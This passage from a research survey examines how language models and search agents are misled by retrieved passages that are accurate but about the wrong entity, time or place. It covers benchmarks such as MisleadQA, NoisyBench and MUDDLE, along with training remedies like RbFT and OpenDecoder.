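| SituatedQA | Location | 184 | The answer for another place |
| AmbigDocs | Entity | 192 | The other Adams Township |

Wang and colleagues did not allow S to share more words with the question than G or F did, so closer wording should not explain S's effect. Two annotators checked each of 150 questions and both approved 149. The other question named Jamie Elliott, but its passages named James Harry Elliott, and it was unclear whether they were the same person.

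### Eight conditions and two rates

Each model answered every question under eight conditions: with no passage, with G, S or F alone, with G and S in both orders, and with G and F in both orders. The prompt contained no instructions on how to use the passages. The six models produced 46,032 answers in all.

The main results cover only questions that a model answered correctly with no passage, because a switch to the lure then shows the effect of the passage. For model m, this set is B. A smaller set, A, contains the questions in B that the model also answered correctly with G alone. For a misleading passage t, which is either S or F, the two measures are:

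lure rate = (questions in B where the model chose the lure with t alone) / |B|

residual lure rate = (lure choices in A with G first + lure choices in A with t first) / (2|A|)

For Qwen3-14B, both sets contain 454 questions. The model chose the lure on 79 of them with S alone, so its lure rate was 17.4%. With both passages, it chose the lure once when G came first and five times when S came first, so its residual lure rate was (1 + 5)/(2 × 454) = 0.7%.

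### How often the models switched

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the lure. The fourth column averages both orders.

| Model | S alone | F alone | S with G | G, then F | F, then G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 63.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.6 | 85.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 77.8 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 30.8 |
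| Gemma-3-12B | 16.4 | 77.9 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 35.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.8 | 76.7 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 30.3 |
| Mean | 29.3 | 75.4 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 38.1 |

With S alone, the models switched to the lure on 29.3% of questions they had just answered correctly, kept the correct answer on 56.8%, and abstained on 12.2%. The switch rate was 20.6% for the five models other than OLMo-2-13B, which followed true passages about the wrong scope almost as often as false ones about the right scope.

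False passages misled every model more. With F alone, the average lure rate was 75.4%, although a system meant to answer from its documents can do little except follow F.

Adding G cut the lure rate for S to 0.9%, but the rate for F was still 21.0%, averaged across both orders. The F errors are harder to call reading errors, because the model has two contradictory claims about the same township and only its memory to choose between them.

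Order made a large difference for F. The models chose the lure on 3.9% of questions when G came first and 38.1% when F came first. For S, the corresponding rates were 0.5% and 1.4%. Both passages came after the question and options, so the first passage was also nearest the question. Wang and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the first passage had an advantage because it came first or because it was near the question.

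Among the three Qwen models, the lure rate with F alone rose with model size, and the largest model also had the highest lure rate with S alone.

### Namesakes misled the models most

Entity mismatches had by far the highest lure rate when S appeared alone, and they were the only group where S still had a noticeable effect when it appeared with G.

| Mismatch and source | S alone | F alone | S with G | F with G |
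|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, FRED | 35.9% | 98.5% | 0.4% | 36.1% |
| Time, SituatedQA | 28.0% | 82.5% | 0.7% | 18.0% |
| Location, FRED | 31.0% | 99.6% | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| Location, SituatedQA | 7.6% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Entity, AmbigDocs | 73.6% | 94.7% | 4.9% | 29.8% |

The 73.6% probably overstates how often a namesake's page overrides a fact the model has learned. Without a passage, the models answered only 42 to 73 of the 192 entity questions correctly, an average of 58. Random guessing among the four options other than "Insufficient information" would get 48 right. Many of the "known" answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, and a model that hasn't learned the population of Adams Township has no basis for rejecting 790.

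A check on 200 questions of all types supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues rearranged the options and kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all three arrangements. The average lure rate fell from 27.7% under the original rule to 17.6% for S, and from 71.1% to 57.9% for F.

Still, the high figure for namesakes may be closer to ordinary use, because the main reason to search is to find facts the model doesn't know. It is less clear that entity mismatches are inherently harder. They all come from one source, and the source can make a large difference, since the two sources of location questions have lure rates of 31.0% and 7.6%.

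### Recognising the mismatch was not enough

One possible explanation is that models don't notice when a passage is about something else. To test this, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions, 40 from each group, and asked the models whether each passage applied to the entity, time and location in the question. They told the models to ignore whether the passage was true.

The models always judged correctly that G applied, and they did so for F 96.0% of the time. But they judged S to be out of scope only 62.4% of the time, even though S always stated its scope. Gemma-3-12B recognised that S was out of scope in 194 of the 200 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 65.

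The researchers then compared these judgments with the models' earlier answers to the questions they could answer without a passage. Where a model wrongly judged that S applied, it had chosen the lure 66.1% of the time when given only S. Where it correctly judged S to be out of scope, it had still chosen the lure 20.3% of the time. Much of the second figure comes from OLMo-2-13B, which chose the lure on 38 of 61 such questions, while the other five models averaged about 12%.

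The models judged and answered in separate requests, and only the judging prompt mentioned entity, time and location. A model may be able to spot the wrong county when asked to check, yet not check while answering.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found something similar with outdated text in *HoH*. They built questions from changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia, so each question has a current answer and an old one. Llama 3.1 70B gave wrong or misleading answers 35.9% of the time when it identified the old passage as outdated but not the new one as current, and 4.2% of the time when it identified both correctly. Rejecting the wrong passage may not help much unless the model also accepts the right one.

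### An instruction to use only what applies

As a possible remedy, Wang and colleagues reran the test with a context-faithful instruction. They told models to use only evidence about the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question, and not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge. If the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory, models were to choose "Insufficient information".

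The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer. The remaining answers were other wrong options.

| Passages | Instruction | Correct | Lure | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | No | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| S alone | Yes | 7.0 | 15.1 | 77.9 |
| G alone | No | 98.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| G alone | Yes | 91.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| S and G | No | 98.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| S and G | Yes | 93.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
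| F and G | No | 77.1 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| F and G | Yes | 42.3 | 12.6 | 44.5 |

With S alone, the instruction prevented about 14 wrong answers and about 50 correct ones per 100 questions. Those correct answers came from memory, which the instruction forbade, so abstaining was the right response. A company that wants every answer to rest on a document might accept that trade. The instruction worked much better for most models than it did on average. Without OLMo-2-13B, the lure rate fell from 20.6% to 5.5%.

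The loss of accuracy when G was present is harder to justify. With G alone, the share of correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, although the passage directly answered the question. Most of this loss came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy fell to 77.9% and 81.3%. Abstention explains little of it, since the models mostly chose wrong options that the passage did not support. The longer prompt may have confused models that had to reply with a single letter, but the experiment changed several requirements at once, so it can't show which one caused the loss.

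The instruction barely helped with F alone, where the lure rate fell from 75.4% to 69.4%. This is expected, because F is about the right township and models were not supposed to correct it from memory.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) found the same weakness in a simpler instruction to abstain when the passages did not contain enough information. Three small models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the time when one of five passages contained a planted false answer. The instruction applies only when there is too little evidence, and a false passage seems to provide enough.

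Setiawan's instruction also lowered the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3% when all five passages supported the right answer, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct. Comparing each answer with the model's own memory reduced answers based on false passages to 13.3%, but it also rejected half of the questions that the models could answer correctly from good passages.

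### Longer and less explicit passages

MisleadQA covers six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 can reason in writing before it answers, but Wang and colleagues turned this off. The questions were multiple-choice, and each passage was short and stated its scope. Wang and colleagues expect out-of-scope text to mislead models more often in real systems, where a passage may not clearly identify its subject.

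Ouyang and colleagues' results support that expectation. When Llama 3.1 70B had one current passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 93.0% of questions correctly. Adding one outdated passage reduced this to 80.8% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4.3% to 14.6%. The outdated passages were true when written, much like an S passage about an earlier year. But they were earlier versions of the same articles, and the questions often implied "now" without giving a date. The model had to compare dates attached to the documents, whereas MisleadQA puts "1997" and "1998" in the sentences themselves.

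Amiraz and colleagues also found an effect larger than 0.9%. Adding one highly distracting passage to the gold passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. This result is only loosely comparable with S, because their distracting passages included sentences that presented a wrong answer as a common belief.

Stronger models with web search can still choose the wrong evidence. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined the errors of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with reasoning turned on. They first gave the model only the gold documents. If it then answered correctly, they put the other retrieved documents back. The most common problem was that the model then failed again.

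Some of the distracting documents were true but out of scope. In one example, the question is about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, counting both artists and people who worked on the albums in other roles. A newer page correctly reports that Taylor Swift has won the most among artists. Hu and colleagues also count outdated and unreliable pages as distractions, so their result doesn't show how often scope was the problem.

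### When retrieval misses the gold document

In MisleadQA, S did little harm when G was also present but a lot when G was absent. In a search system, the harm from an accurate page about a namesake therefore depends heavily on whether the right page also reaches the reader.

Suppose a search always returns the page about the Coshocton County township, and returns the Clinton County page in a share r of cases. If the rates for entity mismatches apply, the expected share of answers that give the lure is:

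r × 4.9% + (1 − r) × 73.6%

With r = 0.80, this is 18.7%, of which 14.7 percentage points come from the one in five searches that miss the right page. With r = 0.95, it falls to 8.4%. Finding the right page more often could therefore prevent many errors, even if the wrong page still appears every time. These figures are rough because the rates come from a small set of questions with clearly labelled passages.

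Retrievers miss the right page fairly often. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the better of two embedding models included the current passage in its top five for 73.1% of questions and the outdated passage for 55.1%. Filtering out wrong documents can do harm if it also removes the right ones. In a separate keyword search, giving newer pages more weight made outdated pages less common, but it also cut the share of searches that found a current page from 87.1% to 70.2%.

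The reader model could still abstain when the right page is missing. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, often gave a wrong answer instead. Newer models may abstain more often.

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari et al., 2026) tested nine models, several of them proprietary, on questions about Iran. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the prompt gives the model only a true statement about his second wife, who was German. In English, such statements lowered average accuracy from 48.3% to 22.8%, and models chose the suggested answer 67.1% of the time, up from 22.7%. The prompt offered no option to abstain, which probably made the effect larger, and the test had no matching false statements for comparison.

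A check for missing evidence could catch the Coshocton passage because the passage names the wrong county. The check would have more trouble with a passage that named no county. Joren and colleagues give the example of "Ali lives in Paris", which doesn't establish the country because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the country is almost certainly France.

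The Harrowmere passage that never mentions Tasmania poses the same problem. For a question about the Ontario library, it looks just like a false statement about Ontario (F in MisleadQA's terms). Adding the Ontario page might then help much less than it did with S, because the two dates would appear to contradict each other.

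## Reasoning models and closely related wrong documents: NoisyBench

The models in MisleadQA answered without reasoning first, and from only one or two short passages. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it has a chance to notice that a passage describes the wrong county. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues tested seven reasoning models from 2025 with far more unhelpful text, using their January 2026 benchmark, NoisyBench. (They are a different team from those behind AmbigDocs and CORG, whose lead authors are also called Lee.)

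When the prompt included closely related but unhelpful documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on one set of multi-hop questions and from 84.0% to 33.0% on another. On a third set of questions about documents, its score barely changed.

### Four versions of each question

Lee and colleagues took 2,766 questions from eleven existing tests. Three of these involve answering from documents. MuSiQue and MultihopRAG have multi-hop questions, while SealQA has questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. The other eight cover mathematics, science, logic, social bias, the use of software tools, and whether a model expresses self-awareness or a wish to survive.

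Each question has four versions, which differ in what comes before it in the prompt.

| Version | Added text |
|---|---|
| No distractor | None |
| Random documents | 100 unrelated documents |
| Random chat | 20 unrelated conversations with a chatbot |
| Hard negative | Text that resembles the question's topic but does not help answer it |

According to the paper's main text, a language model wrote all the hard negatives, but according to the more detailed appendix, the three document tests kept the ones they already had and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. The appendix is probably right. If so, the results for MuSiQue and MultihopRAG are based on the hard negatives already in those tests.

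Lee and colleagues do not state whether the gold passages stayed in the prompt alongside the hard negatives. The passages probably stayed, because the aim was to make each question harder but still solvable. Without them, a low score could mean that the model lacked the evidence.

The scores are also higher than ordinary accuracy would be, because on most of the tests they estimate how often at least one of several attempts, usually eight, is correct.

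### Results by model and task

The table shows each model's score on the document tests, first without added text and then with hard negatives.

| Model | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 → 37.4 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 → 45.5 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 64.4 → 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 → 67.2 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 60.4 → 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 → 64.3 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 60.4 → 37.6 |
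| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 → 22.2 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 54.4 → 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 → 16.2 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 52.8 → 31.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 → 8.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 36.0 → 21.1 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the content of the added text mattered much more than its presence. Random documents lowered its MuSiQue score only to 85.0%, and random conversations to 84.9%. But DeepSeek-R1 did worse on MultihopRAG with random documents (41.0%) than with hard negatives (63.3%).

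Hard negatives affected other tasks unevenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8% to 25.2% on a simulated retail service desk, from 84.4% to 69.8% on science questions, and from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model and is based on a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. That model scored 0.8% on the retail test with hard negatives, which pulled its overall score down to 6.3. With an ordinary average, its score would have fallen from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%.

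The paper gives two different sets of hard-negative scores for Qwen3-30B, and the difference is unexplained. In the main results, the model scored 22.2% on MuSiQue and 28.0% on MultihopRAG. In a later experiment, it scored 46.5% and 61.0% before any extra training. The two runs may have used different settings, but either way the size of this model's drop is uncertain.

### Why SealQA barely moved

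Lee and colleagues do not explain why hard negatives had so little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's SealQA score. SealQA's documents cannot be the whole reason, because gpt-oss-120b showed the opposite pattern, losing 22.8 points on SealQA and only 4.6 on MultihopRAG.

Gemini may have relied less on the documents for SealQA. *SealQA* (2025) reports tests from June 2025 in which web search made little difference to some older models. On the Seal-Hard set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 11.8% without search to 15.0% with it, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 13.8% to 11.8%. If documents seldom help a model answer these questions, adding unhelpful ones may not change its accuracy much either.

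Another possibility is that some of the added text was useful. SealQA's hard negatives come from Google searches for the questions and for related queries, so they could easily include relevant pages. Lee and colleagues print an example for the question of who has won the most Grammys for album of the year. The text labelled as a hard negative lists the engineer and mixer Serban Ghenea with five wins and Taylor Swift, as a performer, with four, so it supports whichever of the two is the expected answer. The printed example may also include the gold document, so it does not prove that the hard negatives contained the answer.

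### When another answer is defensible

The Grammy question also shows how a model could lose marks for a reasonable answer. It does not specify whether engineers count, so a reader could use the text to defend either Ghenea or Swift as the answer.

A clearer problem appears in the social-bias test BBQ, where the correct answer is often that there is not enough information. In one question, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refused to sign a school permission slip, and the model had to identify which of them strictly obeys their husband. Without added text, the model correctly answered that there was not enough information. With a hard negative, it chose Noor, because the added stories described her listening to a man called Omar, apparently her husband, and accepting his view.

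Accepting someone's view is not strict obedience, so the expected answer is still better. But the stories gave the model some evidence where it previously had none. They also used the same names as the question without establishing that they were about the same people. If they were, the stories are weak evidence for "Noor". If not, they are out-of-scope context.

Lee and colleagues used a language model to check for such cases. One of its instructions was to reject any distractor that could be a valid alternative answer under a reasonable interpretation. However, the instructions described each distractor as an incorrect answer option, such as a wrong date, when the actual distractors were long documents. The checks removed only 2.7% of the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall on BBQ, from 94.0% to 60.5%, may therefore partly reflect a change in the evidence. (Lee and colleagues cite this fall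 as an effect of random text, but their results table lists it under hard negatives. With random documents, the score was 90.0%.)

### Longer reasoning, attention and agents

More reasoning did not help the models handle hard negatives. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark in this comparison when hard negatives were present, but more accurate on MuSiQue when they were absent.

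Because this method compares answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the result. But a model may reason longer because it is already confused, so the experiment does not show that stopping it earlier would help.

The added text's similarity to the question seems to be part of the cause. As the text's embedding moved closer to the question's, accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not have the same effect on reasoning length.

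In one failed attempt, a model had to name the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. It correctly identified Texas but kept returning to passages about Tennessee, New York and the Great Lakes, even though it recognised that several passages were about other states. It also attributed a sentence about Nashville being the capital to the document about Dell. It considered Fort Davis, the expected answer, but doubted that a town counted as a city, and chose Austin, where it believed Dell had its headquarters.

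Lee and colleagues also examined attention, the calculation that determines how strongly each part of a prompt influences the next word. When Qwen3-4B answered arithmetic puzzles incorrectly, it gave more attention to an irrelevant sentence than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that distractors mislead models, but the test covered one small model and used puzzles rather than retrieved documents. It also does not show that the extra attention caused the errors.

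Lee and colleagues also built agents that could use a retriever, a calculator and other tools over several steps. The agents beat the models without tools on clean questions but did worse with all three kinds of added text. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents trust tool results too readily and carry early mistakes into later steps, though final scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

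Search agents' scores do not always drop this much. *SEEDS* (October 2026) kept every document containing the answer and replaced 80% of the others with documents on the same topic. The exact-match scores of three standard agents changed by −3.5 to +1.6 percentage points. However, the replacements ranked lower than the documents they replaced, so they may have been less misleading.

### Measuring the harm of a single passage

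NoisyBench often adds many documents at once, which makes it hard to tell which one misled the model. The distracting effect, which Amiraz and colleagues introduced in May 2025, measures one passage at a time:

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question, p is a passage that does not answer it, and P is the probability that the model declines by replying "NO-RESPONSE", as instructed. If a model has a 10% chance of declining when given the Tasmanian page for a question about the Ontario library, the page's distracting effect is 0.9.

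In practice, Amiraz and colleagues calculate only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", which takes little compute because the model does not have to write an answer. However, this measure also counts a failure to follow instructions as distraction. Falcon-3-3B, for example, often answered regardless of the passage.

They called a passage hard if its score was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. They then put a hard or weak passage in a prompt with the gold passage and measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a widely used test, averaging over both orders of the two passages.

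| Model | Accuracy with gold only | Points lost with a weak passage added | Points lost with a hard passage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

The measure therefore predicts harm even when the right passage is present. Passages' distracting effects were also strongly correlated across models, so a passage that misleads one model is likely to mislead others.

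Of the passages a language model wrote for the study, those on a related topic, such as the sentence about Lincoln's son, were the least distracting on average. Passages with a matching name can vary a lot in how distracting they are, as two of the retrieved passages show.

One question was when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but the retriever found a passage about a later English dub that reached the channel in September 2007. This passage got the maximum score of 1.0 for all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even with the gold passage in the prompt.

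Another question was about the origin of the poem "Roses are red". A retrieved passage about Bobby Vinton's song "Roses Are Red (My Love)" scored 0.85 for Falcon-3-7B but 0.00 for Llama-3.3-70B. A shared name was evidently not enough to mislead every model. The *One Piece* passage was probably more misleading because it matched both the series and the channel and gave a date.

The order of passages may matter less in ordinary retrieval than it did for MisleadQA's false passages. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, 2025) found that arranging passages to suit a model's position preferences did no better than shuffling them, because a position that makes the model pay more attention to a useful passage also makes it pay more attention to a distracting one.

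### Separating topic from length

Adding a related document also makes the prompt longer, so either the document's content or the extra length could lower accuracy. *MUDDLE*, from August 2026, separates the two effects with 270 questions about long documents, including academic papers, manuals and financial reports. Each question comes with its source document alone, alongside two or four related documents, or alongside two or four random ones.

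Each added document is 10 to 40 pages long. The random documents for one question are related documents from other questions, so random and related documents have similar lengths and come from the same collection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Source only | Two related | Two random | Four related | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
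| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Two related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than two random ones did, and four lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random ones. Across both document counts, a gap this large would arise about 1.6% of the time if topic made no difference (p = 0.016). Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no consistent effect, and Grok 4.3's accuracy clearly declined only with four related documents.

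Prompt length may still explain part of GPT-5 mini's gap. With two added documents, the median prompt was about 11% longer when the documents were related than when they were random. Each figure also comes from a single run.

These losses are far smaller than those in NoisyBench. The models are newer, but the tasks also differ. *MUDDLE* ties each question to one source document, whereas MuSiQue requires the model to connect several facts. *MUDDLE* also gives the model whole documents, which are more likely than short passages to identify their subject.

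Some of the related documents may well have been about the wrong entity, such as another company's financial report. The screening removed documents that appeared to give the correct answer, but a report with a different company's figure could pass. NoisyBench does not label such documents, so its scores do not show how much harm they did.

#### Other results from 2026

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, all at high reasoning effort, with long sets of retrieved documents about changing facts. They tried ranking the documents by meaning and date, filtering them with a reasoning model, and extracting each document's answer and evidence for comparison. None of these methods matched the models' accuracy with only the gold documents.

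Stronger reasoning models may resist some distractions better. *QMFOL* (June 2026) reported that adding irrelevant rules to logic puzzles hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 less than most other models. But irrelevant rules in a puzzle are quite different from an accurate page about a namesake.

The number of look-alikes could matter as well. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), from September, predicts that accuracy with N hard negatives will be roughly:

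A(N) ≈ a₀ + (1 − a₀)qᴺ

In this formula, a₀ is the accuracy that remains by chance, and q is between 0 and 1, with lower values when each hard negative is more harmful. If a₀ is 0 and q is 0.95, accuracy is about 60% with ten hard negatives and 36% with twenty. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the researchers added more hard negatives, and its wrong answers used values from them. This supports the predicted direction, but the test was synthetic and GPT-4o is an old model.

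### Training a model to use the right source

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies. Changing the prompt made little difference on average for most models, and methods that reorganised the context did not help much either. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples) usually made results worse.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, worked better. The simpler version rewarded correct answers. A second version, called RARE, also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information before answering. Another language model compared the quoted or paraphrased text with a reference.

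RARE could help with a question about the Harrowmere library in Ontario. A model that answers "1934" from memory or by luck would earn the answer reward. To earn the second reward, it would also have to pick out the passage about the customs house in Ontario.

The table shows scores with hard negatives before and after training. The overall score is the harmonic mean across all eleven tests.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
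|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue | 17.5 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Overall | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MuSiQue | 8.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Overall | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | MuSiQue | 46.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | Overall | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE gave the best overall score for all three models, but it did not always improve answers from documents. For the Llama model, training with the answer reward alone did better than RARE on all three document tests. The training text included random documents, random conversations and hard negatives written by a language model, but it did not deliberately include a set of namesakes.

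### RbFT and OpenDecoder

Two other methods train a model to cope with poor retrieval. One is *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, January 2025), which fine-tunes models on two tasks. In the first task, the model labels each document as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In the second, it has to answer correctly even though some or all of the documents are poor.

Averaged over three question sets, RbFT raised the exact-match score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.8% to 48.4% with the original search results. When each document had a 40% chance of being replaced by a poor one, the score rose from 36.8% to 44.4%. When all the documents were replaced, it rose from 11.4% to 31.9%. Both tasks contributed to the last result, since training on only one gave 25.7% or 29.5%.

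Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, instead changed how the model calculates attention. Their January 2026 method gives the model a relevance score for each document, based mainly on the retriever's own score, and builds it into the calculation:

attention = softmax(S · QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ / √d is the usual measure of how well parts of the text match, and S contains the relevance scores. Softmax turns the results into weights, which determine how much of the information in V the model uses. The question and instructions have a score of 1, and each document's score is its relevance divided by the highest relevance in the set. The model then trains with this new calculation on a mixture of good and poor documents.

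Mo and colleagues compared the two methods using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and ten documents per question. The table shows the average word overlap with the correct answers (F1) across five question sets.

| Documents | Ordinary fine-tuning | RbFT | OpenDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search results | 29.7 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Five of ten replaced | 30.0 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| All ten random | 22.8 | 25.5 | 27.7 |

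OpenDecoder's advantage over RbFT was small with ordinary search results and about two points with poorer ones.

#### Neither method trained on namesakes deliberately

Both methods used low-ranked and random documents as training noise. RbFT also used documents in which a language model had replaced the correct answer with a false one. A low-ranked document could happen to be about a namesake, but neither team selected documents for that reason.

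RbFT's labels could even train a model to treat documents about the wrong entity as helpful. Tu and colleagues labeled the retriever's original top five documents as helpful, so if the Tasmanian library page ranked first for a question about Ontario, it would get that label. The low-ranked documents came from below fiftieth place, where the most convincing namesakes are less likely to be.

OpenDecoder has a related weakness, because its main signal comes from the retriever. In the earlier example, the Tasmanian page scored 0.97 and the Ontario page 0.91 for "Harrowmere public library Ontario". Dividing both by the highest score gives 1 and about 0.94, so the wrong page still scores higher. If the search returns only pages about the wrong town, the best-ranked one still gets a score of 1. A score that measures whether the entity matches would be more useful here, and Mo and colleagues' design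 allows for other kinds of score.

A training set for this problem would need highly ranked pages about namesakes, correctly labelled as unhelpful. Amiraz and colleagues came closer by training on the most distracting passages they could find, though they did not select those for shared names either. When none of the passages contained the answer, their training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When a passage did contain the answer, training on ordinary results gave higher accuracy, at 62.4% compared with 59.8%.

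When no retrieved passage is useful, the improvement depends on what the model already knows. Both RbFT and the training by Amiraz and colleagues teach a model to give the correct answer even when the documents do not contain it. That can work for a question about a famous poem, but the model may not know the opening date of a small-town library, and the same training could encourage it to guess when it should abstain.

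## Similarly named universities and places in the records of search agents

A search agent can give the right answer after retrieving documents about something else. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, April 2026) includes five search records. In four of them, an agent answered correctly even though it retrieved no document about at least one entity in the question. The records compare the AutoSearch agent, which was trained to stop searching once it can answer, with the earlier agents Search-R1, StepSearch and HiPRAG. Each search covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three documents.

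| Question | Documents retrieved | Other agent's answer | AutoSearch's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What genre is "Suits"? | Clothing, the word "genre", legal drama | Drama and Sitcom (wrong) | Legal drama |
| What kind of actor was Katie Sagona? | Other people called Sagona, several actresses | Actress (wrong) | Child actor |
| Are Umm Al-Tuyour and Sharqliyya in the same country? | A Saudi town, a Palestinian village, Sharqliyya | Syria (wrong) | Yes |
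| Are Ural Federal University and a Californian university both public? | Older Ural universities, undergraduate degrees | Yes | Yes |
| What region of Argentina is Gualeguaychú in? | Its department, its province, a nearby city | Central region (wrong) | Mesopotamia |

Sun and colleagues chose these records to illustrate AutoSearch's strengths, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. The records also include only a sentence or two from each document.

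### Three universities in the Urals

The full question in the fourth record is "Are Ural Federal University and California State Polytechnic University, Pomona both public universities?" HiPRAG used the whole question as its query and got three documents:

- Ural State University, founded in 1920 in Yekaterinburg
- Ural State Technical University, which has faculties of engineering and economics
- an article on undergraduate degrees, with a passage about the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile

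HiPRAG concluded that both universities in the question were public. To verify this, it sent the same query again, got the same three titles and answered yes.

None of the three titles matches either university in the question, but two are Ural universities that became part of the right one, Ural Federal University, in a merger that began in 2009. Ural State University's part in the merger is in an excerpt in AutoSearch's record, but Ural State Technical University's is not in the printed excerpts.

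A predecessor's page is good evidence for some questions, since two state universities that merge will very likely form another state university, probably in the same city. But the page is poor evidence for anything the merger changed. If the question had been when Ural Federal University was founded, the first document would have suggested 1920, almost ninety years before the merger began.

HiPRAG could also have been right for reasons unrelated to its documents. A guess has a good chance on a yes-or-no question, and the "State" in the Californian university's name may have hinted at the answer. The model may also have learned both facts in training. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash without documents on questions from three multi-hop tests. It answered 17.8% correctly on MuSiQue, 39.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 39.5% on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultihopQA, adding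 the results of a single search lowered its score to 36.1%.

AutoSearch sent the same query without the question mark, and this time the results included a document about Ural Federal University. The printed excerpt describes the merger but not whether the university is public, and again no title refers to the Californian university. Sun and colleagues write that AutoSearch retrieved and interpreted evidence that both universities are public, but the record contains no such evidence for at least the Californian one.

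### Clothing, other Sagonas and a dropped governorate

In the "Suits" record, Search-R1 searched for "what genre is suits" and got articles about the history of suits, suits as clothing, and genre. It wrote that a suit is a type of formal clothing, repeated the query, got the same documents, and answered "Drama and Sitcom".

AutoSearch began with the same query and documents. It then wrote that it had learned from the results that "Suits" is a television series, although the excerpts cover only clothing and genres. Its next query, "what is the genre of suits", returned an article on legal drama, which may have prompted the right answer. Neither agent added "television series" to a query, the obvious way to exclude documents about clothing.

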